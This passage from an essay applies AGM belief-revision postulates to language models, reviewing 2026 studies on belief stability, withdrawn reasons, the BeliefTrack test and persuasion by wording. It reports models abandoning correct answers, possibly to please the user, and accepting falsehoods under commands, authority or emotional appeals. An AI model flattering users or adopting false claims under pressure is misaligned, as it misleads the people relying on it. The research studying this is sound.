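In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) come closer to testing vacuity, the principle that a belief should survive any new statement the agent doesn't already disbelieve. They define the stability of a belief P as the fraction of such statements that, taken as given, leave P above the threshold for belief. A belief that survives 88 of 100 statements has a stability of 0.88.

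They measured this in 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. In place of learning x, the models processed sentences of the form "Given x, P", while a probe read their internal activity and estimated the probability that each sentence was true. Across the models, the median average stability was 0.88 for city locations, 0.71 for medicine uses and 0.74 for word meanings.

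These figures are surprisingly low. Most of the statements x were about other cities, medicines or words, many of them invented, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". Learning such a statement should not change a model's belief that Surat is in India. The models' beliefs may be fragile, or the probe may react to irrelevant changes in a sentence. Dies and colleagues also found that a second way of estimating the probabilities ranked the beliefs similarly but gave much higher stabilities, so the exact figures mean little.

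The stability of a model's belief helps predict how much it will move under pressure. Dies and colleagues paired beliefs that a model held with similar probability but different stability, then had a simulated user disagree with the model three times. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject (83.3%), the model's support for the less stable beliefs moved more on average. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36, so most of the differences could be due to chance. The measure also counts movement in either direction, so a model that became more confident under pressure would count as less steady.

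Dies and colleagues warn against training models to make their beliefs as stable as possible, because a false belief that survives all counterevidence is also very stable. Their measure covers only information that the model doesn't already disbelieve, so it leaves out the case belief revision is meant to handle, where new information contradicts an old belief.

### Withdrawing a reason

Contraction has its own controversial postulate, called recovery, under which an agent who gives up p and then adds it back regains all her old beliefs. Suppose we read that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learn that the book is a novel and stop believing that she had any children. Later, a reliable source tells us that she did have a child. Under recovery, we must believe in the son and the daughter again, though we have no good reason to.

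This happens because contraction removes as little as possible. Our original beliefs implied "If Cleopatra had a child, she had a son and a daughter". That conditional doesn't imply that she had a child, so we could keep it when we stopped believing she had one. If we then learn that she had a child, the conditional leads us to believe again that she had a son and a daughter. Fermé reports in *Revising the AGM Postulates* that recovery and success have attracted more criticism than any other postulates.

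The aim behind recovery, not to lose beliefs unnecessarily, is much less controversial. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested something close to it. In the simplest task, a model has to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Suppose A has 7 points, B has 9, C has 5, and B has priority. The model chooses B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. The answer should still be B, because B has the highest score. In other items someone else has the highest score, so the answer should change.

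Park and colleagues tested ten open-weight models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, on this task and on three adapted from older reasoning benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy after the withdrawal:

| Task | Answer should stay | Answer should change | Should stay, with brief reasoning | Should change, with brief reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 46.7% | 93.1% | 74.5% | 91.8% |
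| Tracking events (bAbI) | 64.5% | 56.4% | 79.8% | 80.1% |
| Logical inference (FOLIO) | 30.9% | 81.3% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| Logical inference (ProofWriter) | 28.6% | 42.3% | 41.2% | 58.4% |

All the models initially chose the right candidate, but many abandoned that correct answer because the user withdrew one of the two reasons for it. In some of the written reasoning, the model excluded the candidate who had lost priority and compared only the other two, as if withdrawing "B has priority" meant that B was no longer eligible. This confuses contraction, which is giving up a belief, with adopting a new one. Some models may also have changed their answers to please the user, since withdrawing a statement can seem like a hint that the answer was wrong.

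The items where the answer should stay the same are the better test of contraction, because B is the right choice whether or not it has priority. Where the answer should change, contraction is not enough. An agent who merely stops believing that B has priority can't conclude that A should win, because B might still have priority. The answer key assumes that nobody has priority unless the prompt says so. This is a natural way to read the instructions, but it adds a belief, which contraction does not do.

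When the answer should stay the same, telling the models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points on average. Further training on similar examples helped much more, but the benefit carried over only partly to other tasks. Park and colleagues did not restore the withdrawn statement, so their study doesn't test recovery. The user also always specifies what to withdraw, so the model never has to make a choice like Mary's between three beliefs.

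### Corrections, repetitions and distractions

*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) introduces BeliefTrack, a test in which the model has to list every hypothesis that still fits the evidence. The model looks for a hidden rule about triples of numbers in one task and a fault in an electrical circuit in the other. Because the list of possible hypotheses is short and fixed, a program can work out the right answer after every turn.

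Suppose the candidate rules include "The numbers are in ascending order" and "The sum is greater than 10". The model is told that 3, 8, 1 does *not* fit the hidden rule. This eliminates the sum rule, because the numbers add up to 12. If a later message corrects the label to "fits", the sum rule becomes possible again and the ascending-order rule is eliminated.

Xu and colleagues counted three kinds of failure: changing a correct list after redundant evidence, giving a wrong list after a correction, and going wrong only when the prompt contained irrelevant material. A model failed an example if it went wrong in any of three attempts. This makes the failure rates higher than they would be for single attempts, since a model with a 10% chance of error each time would fail about 27% of the examples.

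They then trained two models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers. The reward was the overlap between the model's list and the correct one. The failure rates for Qwen 3.5 9B were:

| Task and training | After redundant evidence | After a correction | With irrelevant material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, no extra training | 47.0% | 60.0% | 83.7% |
| Rules, trained on rules | 6.0% | 8.0% | 18.6% |
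| Rules, trained on circuits | 31.0% | 34.0% | 41.9% |
| Circuits, no extra training | 43.2% | 62.7% | 95.4% |
| Circuits, trained on circuits | 12.1% | 15.9% | 16.3% |
| Circuits, trained on rules | 20.0% | 21.4% | 34.9% |

Training cut the failure rate by 70.9% on average across both models, both tasks and all three kinds of failure. That figure includes results on the task a model had not trained on, so the models learned more than the answers to one kind of puzzle. They also improved at ignoring irrelevant material, although the training examples contained none. Describing the right procedure in the prompt helped much less and made Qwen 3.5 9B worse at dealing with corrections. Larger models have the problem too. In a pilot study with 135 rule puzzles containing irrelevant material, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus had error rates ranging from 20.0% to 46.7%.

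The redundant evidence tests a consequence of the AGM postulates, that learning something one already believes changes nothing. Ordinary new evidence requires expansion, and a correction requires contraction followed by expansion. But a correction in BeliefTrack always identifies the mistaken evidence, so the model again never has to choose what to give up. The task's rules also guarantee that the formal evidence is correct, so the model has no reason to doubt it. AGM does not cover the earlier step of deciding which messages count as evidence.

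### Whether to accept the information at all

The success postulate requires an agent who revises its beliefs by p to believe p afterward. This is a bad rule for a chatbot, which shouldn't start to believe that London is the capital of France just because a user writes it.

People don't accept all new information either. In an example from Friedman and Halpern, a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones drops a heavy book and a light one from the tower of Pisa, and they land together. She probably won't abandon her theory after one experiment, though she may after several. Also, if an agent were told "It is raining and it is not raining", success would require her to believe it, and closure would then make her believe every sentence in the language.

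Gärdenfors's reading of the theory avoids this objection because it has an agent revise by p only after she has accepted p. The success postulate is then trivially true, but the theory no longer covers the hardest part, deciding what to accept.

In other logicians' theories, the agent decides whether to accept new information. In semi-revision, she adds the new sentence to her beliefs and then removes whatever she must to restore consistency, possibly the new sentence itself. In selective revision, she may accept only part of what she hears. If James tells Mary that the pharmacy is shut because its owner has fled to Brazil, she might believe only that it is shut. Friedman and Halpern describe a similar idea, in which each observation has a certain strength and is weighed against the beliefs it contradicts.

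They also suggest a way to keep success. An unreliable thermometer may show 30 degrees when the temperature is 20. An agent can safely accept that the thermometer *shows* 30, and then decide what this indicates about the temperature. Likewise, a chatbot can accept that the user *said* London is the capital of France without yet deciding what to believe about France. Acknowledging a user's belief without adopting it relies on the same distinction. How far the chatbot should trust the user depends on the subject, since users are usually reliable about, for example, where their own sister lives.

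### How the wording of a belief affects models

Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, studied when language models accept a false statement. They took 3,458 facts, replaced each with a falsehood, and expressed every falsehood in 19 ways, which gave 65,702 prompts. For example:

- **Command:** "Remember that London is the capital of France."
- **Authority:** "According to Wikipedia, the capital of France is London."
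- **Weak claim:** "The capital of France might be London."
- **Belief report:** "My professor believes the capital of France is London."
- **Emotional appeal:** "Just accept the goddamn truth that London is the capital of France!"

After each prompt, they asked the model whether Paris was the capital and, separately, whether London was. Answering "No" for Paris and "Yes" for London counted as following the prompt, and the reverse counted as keeping to prior knowledge. They excluded all other pairs of answers, along with any fact that the model got wrong without the prompt. The 18 models came from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and had between 1 and 30 billion parameters.

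Commands, emotional appeals and appeals to authority were significantly more persuasive than average, and weak claims were significantly less persuasive. Larger Llama and Gemma models followed the prompt less often than smaller ones. Models trained to follow instructions mostly followed the prompt less often than the versions without that training, though Qwen 3 8B was an exception.

In a later version of the paper, Du and colleagues used ten sentence templates for each kind of wording and left out two models that had learned too few of the facts. The list of persuasive wordings grew to include formal language, suppositions and sentences phrased as if for a child. Questions, counterfactuals and belief reports joined weak claims among the least persuasive. Among model families, Qwen stood out in the first version as especially likely to follow the prompt, while Llama stood out in the later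 one as unlikely to. The findings about commands, authority, emotional appeals and weak claims are more reliable because they appear in both versions.

Some of this sensitivity is reasonable. "My professor believes that p" doesn't imply p, and "might" leaves the question open, so a careful reader would also give these less weight. "If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France" doesn't state that London is the capital. After "Suppose London is the capital of France", a model that answers "Yes, London is the capital" may only be reasoning from the supposition, as the user asked, without believing it. An appeal to authority is at least presented as evidence. The effect of emotional appeals is harder to defend, because swearing at someone provides no evidence about the capital of France.

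AGM assumes that a new sentence carries no information beyond its content, but real messages usually carry more. Friedman and Halpern imagine a trekker in Nepal who finds out that it is raining in Boston and may also conclude that Nepal has cable television. Similarly, the formal wording of "The sovereign capital of the French Republic is London" may suggest that it comes from an official document, and a reader who gives it more weight than the plain version for that reason is not being illogical. The results for tone therefore do not necessarily show that models violate extensionality, even though the two versions have much the same content.

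All the statements in the study were false, so a model that never accepted anything would get a perfect score. But a user couldn't inform that model about an election held after its training ended. A fairer test of when to accept information would include true statements that contradict what a model learned, and would vary the reliability of the sources.

### What a direct test would need

No published study seems to have tested the AGM postulates themselves on language models. The support-withdrawal study comes closest, but it covers only one aspect of contraction.

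A direct test could use invented facts about a fictional town, so that nothing the model learned in training would interfere. The prompt would state that each new message is reliable, which makes success a fair requirement. The tester would ask about a sample of beliefs before and after each message, since nobody can list a whole belief set. Each comparison would need separate conversations that start from the same facts, and several runs to distinguish real differences from random variation. The postulates then suggest what to compare:

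| What to test | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Vacuity | The model's beliefs before and after information that contradicts none of them |
| Extensionality | "Neither shop is open" and "Both shops are shut" |
| Supplementary postulates | Two compatible facts in one message, and the same facts in two messages |
| Revision and update | "The desk lamp is on" and "I have just made sure that the desk lamp is on" |

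Testing which beliefs a model gives up is harder, because AGM allows many choices. But the choices have to fit a single ranking of how firmly the model holds its beliefs. Suppose a model believes p, q and r. When told that p and q are not both true, it keeps p and drops q. In a new conversation, when told that q and r are not both true, it keeps q and drops r. It evidently holds p more firmly than q, and q more firmly than r. So when told in a third conversation that p and r are not both true, it should keep p and drop r. Any other answer violates the postulates, whatever the three sentences are about.

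The same kind of test could check whether models distinguish losing a belief from losing knowledge. Suppose a model is told that James was certain on Monday that the shop was open, and that he learned on Tuesday that it had been shut. The model should answer that James believed on Monday that the shop was open, no longer believes this, and never knew it.
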